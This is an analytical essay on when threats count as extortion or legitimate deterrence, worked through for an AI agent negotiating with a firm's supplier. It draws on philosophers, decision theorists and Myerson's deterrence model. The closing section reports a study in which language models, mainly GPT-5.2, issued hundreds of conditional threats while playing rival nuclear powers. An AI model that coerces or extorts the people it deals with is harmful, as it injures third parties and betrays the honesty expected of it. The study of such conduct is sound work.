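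The philosopher Michael Gorr proposed to avoid the question by letting the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But most people would prefer free electricity, so by that standard a power company threatens its customers whenever it proposes to cut off those who don't pay. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr accepted some odd results. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to change the habit for a fee, the offer is coercive on Gorr's account.

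### What would happen without the speaker

Frankfurt compared the proposal with what would happen if the proposer did not intervene. The course notes *Coercion* (2026) call this the "subtraction baseline". The traveller would keep both her money and her life if the robber were absent, so the robber's proposal is a threat. Bread at $3 is still an offer, because without the baker the customer could not buy a loaf from him at any price.

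Whether the late-paying firm leaves its supplier worse off depends on how much of the firm's involvement the baseline removes. If the baseline removes only the firm's payments, the supplier gets nothing, so even payment after 60 days is an improvement. If it removes the firm altogether, the supplier still has its parts and could have sold them to someone who pays on time.

Stevens finds the same weakness wherever someone withholds a benefit. Suppose a parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. Without the parent's intervention there would be no pocket money at all, so by this baseline the threat counts as an offer. Frankfurt therefore added that refusing someone a benefit is a threat if the recipient can't get it elsewhere, needs it, and faces an unfair or improper price for it. Stevens accepts only the first of these conditions. A man who owes you a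 million dollars and won't pay until you do him a favour is threatening you, even if you are too rich to need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop or lose her job is threatening her, even though it is fair to ask her to stop stealing.

The condition that Stevens keeps matters for distinguishing refusal from harm. Suppose a firm tells its supplier, "Cut your price or we buy elsewhere." If the firm buys 2% of the supplier's output, the supplier risks losing a small customer. If the firm buys 80% and there are no other buyers, the supplier may risk having to close. An agent for a dominant buyer could therefore do as much damage by refusing to buy as by filing a report.

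Zimmerman would also exclude from the baseline whatever the speaker did earlier to weaken the other party. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to him, someone offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than destitution, but if the employer has been preventing people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with what the person could have had by leaving and calls the offer coercive. A firm that drove away a supplier's other customers and then asked for a discount would be doing much the same thing.

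Wertheimer thought that the right baseline depends on what is at issue, such as whether a contract is valid or whether someone is to blame for a crime. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another set of course notes, describes three tests he considered: a statistical test, a moral test and a "phenomenological" test, based on how the proposal seems to the recipient. If someone will rescue a drowning man only for $10,000, the proposal is an offer under the statistical test, because the man would otherwise drown. Under the moral test, it is a threat if the rescuer has a duty to save him.

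A developer has to decide which messages to let its AI agent send. The phenomenological test is a poor guide, because under it ordinary haggling could count as a threat if the supplier takes offence easily. The statistical test favours whoever has behaved badly for longest. The moral test fits best of the three, provided that the agent is also forbidden to sell its silence.

### Would the target want to be known for giving in?

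Writers on decision theory have approached the problem from the target's side, because they want an agent that resists extortion without turning down good trades. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong describes extortion as a demand that the target give the speaker something or suffer harm, and brinksmanship as a demand for a better offer, backed by a threat to destroy the deal and hurt the other side. He notes that the two sound alike, and says he has argued that extortion differs little from an offer of trade apart from the "default point". The default point still has to be defined.

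A comment below Paul Christiano's essay *Implicit extortion* suggests a test that doesn't require specifying a baseline. You are facing extortion if others' expectation that you will pay makes you worse off, and trade if it makes you better off.

Figures from the essay show why the expectation matters. A manipulator repeatedly demands $100 from a target and answers each refusal with an attack that costs the manipulator $500 and the target $150. Over ten demands, a target that always pays loses $1,000, while one that always refuses loses $1,500 if the attacks continue. But a manipulator who knew the target would never pay would have no reason to attack, and the target would lose nothing. Christiano is concerned with agents that learn by trial and error. An agent that pays nine times and refuses once to see what happens gives the manipulator $900 for a single $500 attack.

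The test is easy to apply to the firm and its supplier with some simple numbers. Suppose the supplier earns 20 from the firm's orders, a 10% price cut would cost it 10, and an extra year of orders would be worth 16. Copying the firm's customer list would bring it 5. Reporting or suing the supplier would cost the firm more than it recovered, so the firm would do neither to a supplier that was sure to ignore the threat. (This leaves out any effect on other suppliers.)

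| Message from the firm's agent | Supplier earns, if known to comply | Supplier earns, if known to refuse | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cut your price by 10% or we report you." | 10 | 20 | Extortion |
| "Cut your price by 10% and we will sign for another year." | 26 | 20 | Trade |
| "Cut your price by 10% or we buy elsewhere." (The firm has a cheaper seller.) | 10 | 0 | Trade |
| "Cut your price by 10% or we buy elsewhere." (The firm has no cheaper seller.) | 10 | 20 | Extortion |
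| "Copy our customer list and we sue." | 20 | 25 | Extortion |

Like Elhauge's test for contrived threats, this test separates the two versions of "we buy elsewhere", because both tests depend on what the firm would do if pressure were useless. It also treats the threat to sue as extortion, because a supplier with a reputation for ignoring lawsuits could copy the list and keep the 5, so a reputation for complying leaves the supplier worse off. The test counts everything the target would gain by refusing, even gains it has no right to, so like Elhauge's it needs a separate question about entitlement.

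Late payment shows the same gap. The firm breaks its contract by paying after 60 days, whatever its reason. If it pays late because it is short of cash, it would pay a supplier that never gave discounts just as late. The supplier may then gain from being open to a deal, so the message counts as trade. If the firm pays late only to obtain discounts, the message is extortion.

One reader of Christiano's essay doubted the test because people pay only when they expect to be better off for it. He asked how it would classify a $5 hamburger, a $60 payment to keep someone from locking your storage unit, and a café where your latte "might be made with a little less care" if you don't tip. The hamburger is trade, because a customer known never to pay for hamburgers gets none. The lock is extortion if its only point is to collect $60, because nobody would lock out someone sure not to pay. The latte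 case depends on how the barista would treat a customer who was never going to tip, and the customer has no good way of finding that out.

### Nesov's objection

Nesov doubts that a default can separate blackmail from trade. By the time an agent has to answer a threat, the situation in which nobody threatened it no longer exists, so he asks how the agent can tell the two apart by looking only at the payoffs. Without a default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, and not blowing up someone's car counts as a charitable gift. He hypothesizes that "blackmail" is how it feels when the mind solves a hard problem by methods people can't observe and then suggests not cooperating. The advice not to respond to blackmail relies on that intuition to solve most of the problem.

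In the comments below the essay, one reader replies that the threatener could have chosen not to threaten, and would have chosen that if the target had convincingly committed to refuse. Another commenter objects that all such alternatives are equally unreal once the threat has arrived, so the default might as well be a world in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, hands out $1,000. The reader answers that no commitment by the target could have brought that world about, but a commitment to refuse could have prevented the threat. He also gives a simpler version of the test from Christiano's discussion, which is that you want a trader to pick you but a threatener to pick someone else.

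The reader's argument is stronger for a rule of conduct, because a developer decides how an agent will behave before any particular threat exists, while the situation without a threat is still possible. But Nesov's complaint about the label still applies. If a developer tells an agent never to extort anyone, the agent has to sort its messages into extortion and trade using whatever baseline it picked up in training.

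A target "known to refuse" is similarly hard to define. Another reader proposed asking what the other side would do if it thought you could not respond to incentives, and someone replied that such an agent is not well defined. The table avoids this problem by assuming that the supplier refuses the one message under discussion. A supplier that refuses only extortion would already need a way to recognise extortion.

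### What the agent would have to know

Each baseline requires different information, and outsiders can check some of it much more easily than the rest.

| Baseline or test | What the agent has to know | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | How the parties dealt with each other before the first message | Invoices, payment dates and past prices |
| What the other party has a right to | The contract and the law | The written terms, but less where the contract is silent |
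| What would happen without the speaker | The other party's alternatives and how much it depends on the speaker | Market prices and perhaps sales records |
| What the other party prefers | Its wishes | Little beyond its own word |
| Whether a reputation for complying pays | How the speaker would treat someone sure to refuse | Very little from the message alone |

The firm's agent will usually have the contract and the payment history. It will know much less about how much the supplier depends on the firm, which the supplier has a reason to exaggerate. To apply the reputation test, the agent needs to know its own principal's plans, which the supplier can't see. The operator can check the agent's side of this by running the agent repeatedly against a simulated supplier that never gives in, the same kind of test that exposes false warnings.

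For a rule that other parties can check, the best status quo is therefore the contract and the law as they stood before the agent's first message. Past dealings can fill in what the contract leaves open, as long as they don't turn a breach into a norm. If the agent waits for the contract to expire, the supplier is then free to ask for 100, so "Do not charge us more than 90 or we report you" demands a concession even though it is worded as a prohibition. A demand to return something the supplier took would restore the status quo instead of changing it. The freighter's case is harder because the two sides disagree about who has a right to the channel, and neither the patrol boat's captain nor an agent advising him could settle that by consulting the records.

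## The moral case for threatening in someone's defence

A contract can show that the supplier has no right to copy the firm's customer list without showing that the firm may threaten harm to protect the list, or inflict that harm once the supplier has copied it. By then the threat has failed and the harm can't undo the copying. Moral philosophers have studied this problem mostly through self-defence and punishment, where the harms are much worse than anything a purchasing agent would threaten.

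### From self-protection to punishment

Most people accept that someone under attack may use force to stop it. Punishment is harder to defend because it comes after the attack. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), the philosopher Warren Quinn tried to derive the right to punish from the right to protect oneself, by way of the right to threaten.

In *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990), the philosopher Daniel Farrell reconstructs the case for allowing an imaginary device that detects a particular wrong and automatically inflicts a fixed penalty on whoever commits it. Once the owner has switched it on, nobody can turn it off for a set period, and the owner tells everyone about it. The argument is that installing the device hurts nobody. It lowers the chance that innocent people will be harmed and raises the chance of harm to people who go on to attack them.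 Those people had no right to attack, so the device takes away no freedom they were entitled to.

Quinn holds that setting a device to impose a penalty is morally equivalent to making an ordinary threat, so a person who may set the device may also threaten the penalty and impose it himself. On this view, a system of punishment is fundamentally a system of self-protective threats. Since subjecting a criminal to the threat didn't violate his rights, punishing him doesn't either.

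Critics attack the comparison with devices. Cogley (2017) points out in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment* that the owner of a device has no further choice to make once someone has done the wrong. The owner foresees the harm but doesn't intend it, whereas someone who punishes has to decide to hurt a particular person. Farrell makes the related point that installing a device is one action, while threatening and then carrying out the threat are two, so justifying the threat may not justify carrying it out.

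How closely software resembles Quinn's device depends on what the software can still decide. A script that cancels the contract whenever it detects copying is nearly the same as the device. An agent that reads the supplier's explanation and then chooses what to do is in the position of a person, and its choice needs its own justification. The script would also punish a supplier it had wrongly identified as the copier, so it may be harder to defend than it looks.

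### Acting for someone else

Quinn did not think that deterring other people could by itself justify punishing an aggressor. Punishing him for that reason alone would use him as a means, which Kant's moral philosophy forbids. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, argues that the right of self-protection on which Quinn relies does justify punishing an aggressor to deter others. He adds that other people, including state officials, may punish an offender to vindicate his potential victims' right of protection.

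If Otsuka is right, someone who has suffered no injury may still act on a victim's behalf. Cogley reaches a similar result from a principle about distributing harm fairly. When one person's wrongful conduct makes it inevitable that either he or an innocent person will be harmed, others may make him bear the harm, if it is proportionate. In his example, Chris attacks Kari to get her marijuana and she can't defend herself, so a third person, Tony, may hurt Chris to protect her. But if Kari could escape by blowing smoke in Chris's face, nobody may hurt him, because the harm is no longer inevitable.

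So the permission can pass to an agent, but the agent gets no more permission than its principal had. If the firm may not leak the supplier's files, its agent may not threaten to leak them on the firm's behalf. The principle also permits more than a developer would want. Kari never hired Tony, and the same reasoning would let the firm's agent threaten the supplier on behalf of another customer if the agent believed the supplier was cheating that customer. An agent usually knows little about other people's disputes, so a developer has good reason to confine it to claims its principal has asked it to protect.

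The condition that harm must be necessary also matters more for a firm than for Kari. Elzein (2021) argues in *Deterrence and Self-Defence* that self-defence justifies causing harm only when no relatively harmless alternative exists. She is writing about governments, which have many ways of preventing crime besides punishing it and often fail to use them. The firm could send the supplier only the addresses needed for the next day's deliveries. If it could easily do this and hasn't done so, its case for punishing a supplier that copies the whole list is weaker, though the supplier is still in the wrong.

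### What an earlier warning changes

Farrell thinks a deterrent threat is fairly easy to justify if it meets three conditions. The threatener must aim it at the potential wrongdoer, not at innocent people the wrongdoer cares about, and must keep the penalty proportionate. The threatener must also intend to prevent a wrong, not to stop someone from doing what they have a right to do. The threat "If you bid against us for the hospital contract, we stop buying your parts" is a deterrent, but it fails the last condition.

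Farrell denies, however, that a right to make a threat always includes a right to carry it out. Suppose two people are alone on an island and one of them, fearing murder, threatens to kill the other if he attempts it. The other man tries and fails, then has a complete change of heart, and there is conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again. Killing him now would protect nobody. A device that retaliates automatically would still kill him, and if making a threat were morally equivalent to setting up such a device, the intended victim would be permitted to kill him too. Farrell thinks only an appeal to retribution could justify that killing, and he wants a theory that doesn't rely on retribution.

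An earlier warning does matter when the danger continues. In another version of the case, the victim could justify locking up his attacker for six months even without a warning, because that would restore the security the victim had before the attack. But he had threatened two years, roughly the time needed to deter a second attempt. Farrell believes the victim may now impose the two years.

The attacker can reasonably reply that the victim needs the extra eighteen months partly to protect his credibility, which he chose to put at stake by making the threat. Farrell concedes that the attacker alone did not force this choice on the victim. He answers by treating threatening and enforcing as one strategy. If decent people could make threats but never enforce them, anyone who ignored one threat would show that the rest were empty, and decent people would be easier to attack. Someone has to bear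 the added risk, and Farrell thinks it is fairer to put it on wrongdoers who knew what would happen to them.

The firm may do many of the things its agent could threaten, such as bring an ordinary lawsuit for damages, without having warned anyone. Farrell's argument matters more for harms that need a special reason. Suppose the agent has told the supplier that the firm will publicise any copying. One of the supplier's employees copies the list, and within the hour the supplier deletes the copy, dismisses the employee and apologises. If nobody else knew of the threat and there is no danger of a repeat, publicity protects no one, and on Farrell's view the firm should drop the matter. If twenty other suppliers have received the same message, the firm has more reason to go ahead, because sparing this one would weaken the threat to the others.

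### May one threaten more than one may do?

Suppose a man finds a thief carrying off his television. He may not shoot the thief merely to save the television, but Finkelstein and Katz say in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats* (2008) that the most widely held view is that he may threaten to. Similarly, the Model Penal Code, a model for American criminal statutes, does not count producing a weapon as deadly force if the person's purpose is limited to making the other side believe he will use it if necessary.

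A man who threatens to shoot a thief is easier to defend if he is bluffing, since he is only trying to frighten the thief. The case is harder if he means it. Many philosophers hold that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do, a view that Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, discusses as the Wrongful Intentions Principle. They used it during the Cold War to argue that a state may not threaten nuclear retaliation if it would be wrong to carry it out. On the other side, Finkelstein and Katz observe that threatening to shoot is a much smaller intrusion than shooting. A more effective threat also makes it less likely that anyone will be shot.

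But allowing the sincere threat creates a problem. If the owner may sincerely threaten to shoot, it seems he may also set up a spring gun that fires automatically, provided that he posts a notice. The legal theorist Larry Alexander defended such devices by analogy with an owner who keeps his valuables on a dangerous mountain top, and who needn't move them because a thief has vowed to reach them or die trying. But if the owner may let a spring gun shoot the thief, it is hard to see why he may not shoot the thief himself. That contradicts the argument's starting assumption that nobody may kill to protect a television. Alexander accepted similar results. Finkelstein reports that Alexander's account would let a town install a machine gun to fire on people who trespass on the courthouse lawn, as long as it publicised the gun.

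Finkelstein and Katz look for a step to reject and find none of the options compelling. One option is to distinguish the man from the spring gun, because he decides to shoot after the threat has failed, when shooting can no longer deter this thief. They reply that a person can make himself almost as automatic as a gun by refusing to reconsider. They are therefore inclined to accept that a threat can sometimes make an otherwise impermissible act permissible, but only if the threat and its execution, taken together, are proportionate to what they protect, which rules out threatening a nuclear strike to keep people off a lawn.

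A proportionality limit has to apply to the threatened harm itself, however seldom anyone expects to inflict it. Suppose the firm can choose between two threats to protect a list worth 20. The mild threat would cost a supplier 10, and one supplier in ten would ignore it. The other would ruin the supplier at a cost of 500, and only one in a thousand would ignore it. The average harm per supplier is 1 for the mild threat and 0.5 for the ruinous one. A test that multiplies harm by its probability would therefore favour the ruinous threat, which also protects the list better. But sooner or later the firm would carry out that threat and destroy a business over a list worth 20.

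Farrell holds that a threatener may go exactly as far as he could in direct self-defence against the same wrong. Finkelstein raises a problem for this view in a criticism of Quinn, arguing that it is permissible to kill a man to stop him from committing rape, but that death is too severe a punishment for rape. People seem to allow more harm when it can still prevent the wrong. An agent that carries out a failed threat always acts after the wrong, so the lower limit, which applies to punishment, is better suited to it. Using this limit may weaken deterrence only a little, since the research on crime that Elzein cites links deterrence to the certainty of punishment rather than its severity.

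### An agent that cannot bluff

The homeowner can threaten more than he may do because he can bluff. Some AI agents are not supposed to bluff. Anthropic, for example, asks Claude to be honest with the other party in a negotiation. Such an agent may say that the firm will do something only if it believes the firm intends to. If the act would be wrong, the agent can announce it only by lying or by taking part in a plan to do wrong. An honest agent that also refuses to plan wrongful acts may therefore threaten only what it is permitted and prepared to carry out. If ruining the supplier over a customer list would be disproportionate, the agent may not threaten to do it, even if the threat would almost certainly work.

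Finkelstein connects threats to actions in a similar way, without assuming that anyone is honest. She writes that a single bluff may work, but people eventually see through the bluffs of a large institution such as a police force. An AI model that negotiates for thousands of firms is more like a police force than a homeowner, because the other parties could compare what it announced with what happened. Finkelstein uses the connection to justify more violence. She argues that if the plan of threatening and then carrying out the threat is justified as a whole, the act may be justified too. A developer can reason in the opposite direction by first deciding which acts the agent may take, so that an honest agent can threaten only those acts.

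Bluffing is also objectionable for reasons that have little to do with honesty. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White 2017) describes a case in which Gray tells Black that she will break his finger unless he gives her information to which she has no right. Black believes her and talks. White thinks that Black has the same complaint whether or not Gray meant the threat, and that his main complaint is not that she lied to him.

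An agent can't easily meet the condition of being "prepared" to carry out a threat, because it usually can't decide on its principal's behalf to sue. If the firm hasn't made up its mind, the agent can truthfully say only that the firm may sue. On Farrell's view, the firm may also find later that it has no good reason to carry out the threat. If it sincerely intended to sue and changed its mind for a reason it didn't foresee, the threat wasn't a lie. But if the firm already knows that it would forgive a supplier that deleted the list and apologised, its agent can't honestly say that it will sue whatever happens. Admitting this weakens the deterrent somewhat, but it also gives the supplier a reason to delete the list.

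### Why compellent threats seem worse

The arguments from self-defence all begin with a wrong that endangers someone innocent. A firm that wants a 10% discount has no such wrong to prevent, so it can't use these arguments. But that doesn't explain what is wrong with its demand, since people often make demands of each other and back many of them with consequences.

White argues that wrongful coercion shifts responsibility onto the victim. A mugger, like everyone else, is responsible for making sure she doesn't shoot people. When she says she will shoot unless her victim hands over his wallet, she refuses that responsibility and leaves it to him to make sure she doesn't shoot. He should not have to do that, and she has wronged him even if she never fires. So there is a presumption against threatening to do anything that would be wrong to do.

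The size of the threatened harm does not by itself determine whether a threat is wrong. White compares two supervisors who want an employee to hand in his reports. One threatens to fire him, and the other threatens to slash his tyres. Losing a job is worse than losing four tyres, but only the threat to slash the tyres is wrong. Similarly, a private investigator may refuse to look for stolen jewels unless the owner pays $1,000, but a police detective may not, because he already has a duty to investigate.

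On this explanation, compellence is not wrong in itself. The supervisor who wants the reports is making a compellent threat, and White sees nothing wrong with it. But his opening example of wrongful coercion is a deterrent threat, in which Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu or he'll be sorry. Compellent threats probably have a worse reputation because the familiar examples are robbery and blackmail, in which someone demands what he has no claim to, while the familiar deterrent threats protect people and their property.

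Blackmail needs a further argument, because the blackmailer often threatens something he is free to do. In White's example, Red knows that Gold is having an affair and might be justified in telling her spouse. Whether he should depends on whether the reasons for telling justify the pain it will cause. If Red offers to keep quiet for money, he lets Gold's payment settle a question he should settle by his own judgement. If he says he will tell the spouse unless Gold confesses, he may still be using that judgement, and White does not find this threat objectionable in the same way, although both demands are compellent.

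White's account also explains what is wrong with selling silence, which counted as an offer under a baseline built on the supplier's rights. The table applies his reasoning to the firm. The last two rows assume that the supplier has broken a safety rule.

| Message from the firm's agent | Kind | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If you start competing with us, we will leak your files." | Deterrent | Wrong | The firm may not leak the files. |
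| "Delete the copy you made of our list or we sue." | Compellent | Permissible | The firm may sue, and the copying is its reason for suing. |
| "Fix the fault by Friday or we report you." | Compellent | Permissible | The report still depends on safety. |
| "Cut your price by 10% or we report you." | Compellent | Wrong | The report now depends on the price. |

White also allows some threats that demand something the speaker has no right to, such as a car buyer's threat to go elsewhere unless the dealer adds an extended warranty. Declining to buy a car normally needs no moral justification, so the buyer does not shift responsibility to the dealer. By the same reasoning, the firm could say "Cut your price or we buy elsewhere" even if it had no cheaper seller and would go on buying if it could not make the threat. Under Elhauge's test, that message is a contrived threat.

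Another of White's cases might narrow the gap. An author threatens to burn the only copy of his book unless someone goes out with him. He has a right to burn it, but White thinks he wrongs her by making her responsible for saving him from his own folly. A firm that threatens to leave its supplier when leaving would hurt the firm is also threatening to act against its own interests. But the comparison is weak, because the supplier is worried about its own sales, not the firm's welfare. Extending White's point to the firm would also count against threatening to sue at a loss to protect the customer list. White could still allow that threat, because he accepts that the aim of preventing a wrong can outweigh the presumption against a threat.

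A ban on all threats made to obtain concessions is therefore stricter than White's account of coercion requires. A developer who wants such a ban needs another reason for it, such as the harm that contrived threats do to bargaining.

Joe Carlsmith, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, offers a broader reason in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (2025), where he considers whether people should threaten AI systems to keep them cooperative. He argues that a world full of carried-out threats is bad for nearly everyone, because agents commit themselves to harming one another even when the harm no longer serves a purpose. His argument applies most strongly to extortion, where the threatener creates the danger and nobody loses protection if he makes no threat. It barely applies to a warning of something that would happen anyway. A deterrent threat against a real wrong falls in between,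 since carrying it out after it fails can be as destructive as carrying out an extortionist's threat. Carlsmith's argument gives the firm a reason to keep the threatened harm small and to prefer a threat that would do some good if carried out, such as closing a careless supplier's access to the firm's data.

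## What makes a deterrent threat work, and how language models have used threats

A deterrent threat has no effect on someone who expects the same punishment whether or not they comply. If a firm threatens to punish its supplier for copying a customer list, the supplier will compare what happens if it copies the list with what happens if it doesn't. The threat can therefore fail even if the firm has every right to make it. The economist Myerson (2018) bases his account of deterrence on this point in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, and thinks that voters in particular tend to overlook it.

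### Myerson's condition

According to Myerson, a threat deters in proportion to the chance that the threatener would punish an adversary who provoked him, minus the chance that he would punish the adversary even without a provocation. Call these chances p and q, both as the adversary estimates them. If the punishment costs the adversary h and the provocation gains him g, then attacking is worth g − ph to him on average, and holding back is worth −qh. He does better by holding back if

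(p − q) × h > g.

Suppose that copying the list is worth 10 to the supplier and that the firm's penalty would cost it 40. The supplier puts the chance of the penalty at 50% if it copies the list and at q = 10% if it doesn't. Copying then adds 0.4 × 40 = 16 to its expected losses and brings in only 10, so the threat works. If q rises to 30%, copying adds only 8 to its expected losses, so the supplier copies. The firm punishes copying as often and as severely in both cases, but it now punishes honest suppliers more often. With these numbers, the threat stops working once q reaches 25%.

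The same reasoning applies to compellent threats, as in Bob's calculation when Alice demanded $1,000. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) mentions the view that the United States planned to invade Iraq in 2003 regardless of how Iraq responded to its demands. If Iraq's leaders believed this, they had little reason to comply, no matter how much they feared an invasion.

Myerson's q is the chance that the firm punishes a supplier that has obeyed. It is easy to confuse with Elhauge's question, which is whether an act would happen anyway. Even if the firm would cut off careless suppliers anyway, warning them can change their behaviour, because a careful supplier keeps its access. The warning deters nobody if the firm is about to cut off every supplier, including the careful ones.

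Myerson also objects to the idea that a deterrer should be unpredictable. Surprise helps with the time and place of a strike, but the adversary should know what will provoke the punishment and how severe it will be. The firm can keep quiet about when it checks its access logs, but it should tell suppliers what counts as copying and what the penalty is. Hinting at drastic action without stating conditions may mainly frighten a party's own allies, who then look for someone safer to rely on.

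### Punishing the wrong party

An AI agent that guards a customer list will rarely see anyone copy it. The agent may notice an unusual download, or hear from customers that a competitor has called them, and then have to work out who is responsible. Each time it punishes an honest supplier by mistake, other suppliers have more reason to think honesty won't protect them. The table compares four agents that each impose a penalty of 40 on suppliers that could gain 10 by copying.

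| Agent | Chance of punishing a copier (p) | Chance of punishing an honest supplier (q) | Expected penalty added by copying | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes few mistakes | 50% | 10% | 16 | Yes |
| Makes many mistakes | 50% | 30% | 8 | No |
| Acts on weak evidence | 70% | 50% | 8 | No |
| Demands strong evidence | 40% | 5% | 14 | Yes |

The agent that requires strong evidence deters copying, even though it lets most copiers go. The agent that acts on weak evidence catches the most copiers but doesn't deter copying, so a developer who judged the agents only by how many copiers they caught would choose one of the two that fail to deter.

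Larger penalties can make up for an agent's mistakes, but honest suppliers then lose more. The agent that makes many mistakes could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 50. An honest supplier would then lose more than 15 on average from dealing with the firm, compared with 4 under the agent that makes few mistakes. If the agent is as likely to punish honest suppliers as copiers, no penalty is large enough to deter copying.

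Punishment can also meet Myerson's condition and still be unfair. Suppose the agent that makes few mistakes deals with 100 suppliers, five of which copy the list because they stand to gain far more than 10. On average it punishes 2.5 of those five and 9.5 of the 95 honest ones, so nearly four out of five suppliers it punishes have done nothing wrong, and the moral arguments for harming a wrongdoer don't apply to them.

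Mistakes also make each supplier's behaviour depend on what it expects of the others. Suppose two suppliers hold the same list, and the agent can tell when it has been leaked but not by whom, so it punishes one of them at random. A supplier that copies the list has a 50% chance of being punished, but so does one that doesn't copy if the other does. If r is the chance that the other supplier copies, then q is 0.5r, and the threat works only if 20(1 − r) is greater than 10, so r must be below 50%. Each supplier therefore behaves if it thinks the other probably will, and otherwise both may copy. Punishing both after every leak would work for any r below 75%, but it would hurt an honest supplier whenever the other one cheated. It is better to give each supplier a slightly different list, with a few invented customers in it, so that the agent can tell who leaked it.

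Automatic retaliation makes punishment more certain, but it also makes mistakes harder to stop. Slantchev points out that an alarm sensitive enough to catch a scattered missile attack will sometimes be set off by something harmless, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. During the Cold War, the United States kept many of its bombers in the air. In a crisis, they would fly to holding points outside Soviet territory and turn back unless they received an explicit order to attack, so a broken radio would prevent an attack rather than cause one. Automatic retaliation is common in trade policy, where many countries respond to foreign export subsidies with import duties, but a government can lift a duty imposed by mistake.

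An agent could follow the same principle by suspending a supplier's access automatically and leaving lawsuits and reports to a human reviewer. If the alarm was false, the firm can restore access within the hour. Some copiers will escape because the reviewer hesitates, but if the reviewer is competent, the benefit of protecting honest suppliers should outweigh that.

### Resolve and restraint

Myerson says that a deterrer needs others to believe in both its resolve to punish a provocation and its restraint in leaving alone anyone who complies. This restraint is the assurance in Schelling's account. Myerson argues that a deterrer should not want its adversaries to believe the familiar warning that appeasement only encourages further demands, because people who obey its threats are appeasing it. If they expect it to demand more each time they give way, they may decide to fight now.

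Angry statements can therefore do harm. They may convince the supplier that the firm will punish copying, but also that the firm is looking for an excuse. Restraint is sometimes enough on its own. Myerson considers an adversary who plans to act only because he feels he must retaliate for something done to him earlier. For example, a supplier might threaten to withhold parts because the firm has been paying late, and a believable promise to pay on time could remove its reason.

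A country's strength largely determines whether its resolve or its restraint is harder to prove. Fighting is dangerous for a weak country, so others may doubt that it will fight over anything but its most vital interests. A strong country can limit the damage to itself in more kinds of conflict, so others more easily believe its threats but have less reason to trust its promises. For example, a small customer might impose the penalty of 40 on 45% of copiers and 5% of honest suppliers. A dominant customer that can replace any supplier in a day might impose it on 90% of copiers and 70% of honest suppliers, because it also drops suppliers whenever that is convenient. The expected penalty is then 16 higher for copiers than for honest suppliers with the small customer, but only 8 higher with the dominant one.

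Myerson concludes that a reputation for obeying international law may be most valuable to the most powerful country. He wants neutral observers to judge whether a punishment was justified, because observers the deterrer controls would never criticise the punishment and hostile observers would never support it. A dominant firm could similarly agree not to penalise a supplier until an independent arbitrator had decided whether the supplier copied the list. The firm would give up some freedom to punish, but its suppliers would have more reason to believe that they won't be penalised if they are honest.

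Domestic politics may discourage restraint, because voters often see the need for resolve more easily than the need for restraint. Myerson suggests this may come from their trust in their own leaders. A firm's owner could judge an agent with the same bias. The owner will hear about a supplier that copied the list and went unpunished, but perhaps not about honest suppliers that left because they feared a false accusation.

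### Small steps across a fixed line

A deterrent threat can also fail because the adversary never does anything large enough to trigger it. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling traces these "salami tactics" to childhood. A child who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Adults often pretend that a small trespass was an accident, so they can withdraw without embarrassment if anyone objects and set a precedent if nobody does.

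Suppose the supplier copies the customer list one tenth at a time. The supplier gains 1 from each tenth, and the firm loses 2. A lawsuit would cost the firm 5 more than it recovered, so suing over a single tenth makes little sense unless the firm needs to deter others. If the supplier knows this, p is close to zero at every step, so the threatened penalty of 40 has almost no effect and the supplier has the whole list after ten steps.

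One remedy is to make small steps impossible. Slantchev imagines the Soviet Union taking over West Berlin in steps that each fall short of an invasion, starting with military advisers, then tanks for training, border incidents and finally a closed road. American troops in Europe were too few to defeat the Soviet army, but their presence meant that a real attack would have to be large and unmistakable. The firm could similarly keep the list on its own system and show the supplier one address at a time. To get the whole list, the supplier would then have to break in, which would be hard to pass off as an accident.

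Schelling also suggests punishing small trespasses occasionally and at random when nobody can draw a precise line. If the firm imposed the full penalty on 5% of small thefts, a supplier would lose 2 on average for each tenth of the list it took, and gain only 1. A supplier that took all ten would have about a 40% chance of being punished. This needn't conflict with Myerson's advice to be predictable, as long as the firm punishes only suppliers that have taken something. But Schelling also thinks a reputation for being "occasionally unreasonable" may help, and an unreasonable firm may seem likely to punish honest suppliers too. A penalty of 40 for a theft worth 2 to the firm would also be hard to justify.

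Myerson prefers to match the response to the offence. A contract might charge the supplier a fixed sum for each customer record it took, so that the firm would not have to choose between ruinous punishment and none. He also recommends stating the conditions of a threat as general principles, because no list can cover everything an adversary might try. But outsiders can check whether an agent has followed a contract's exact terms more easily than whether it has followed a principle. Requiring an agent to justify its threats by the contract will therefore make it easier to hold to account, but will also make it easier for an adversary to find actions the terms don't cover. Giving the arbitrator some freedom to interpret the terms would reduce this problem without letting the agent decide for itself what justifies a threat.

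### Threats in a simulated nuclear crisis

The conditions for successful deterrence are hard to observe between companies, but researchers have recorded language models threatening each other in games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

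On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then wrote a public signal of its intentions and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the signal. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so a model learned of a threat at the same time as it learned what its rival had actually done. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

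Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you X, I will Y". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases, or 27%, and kept up or raised its level of violence in the other 208. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, Claude made 34, and Gemini made the other ten.

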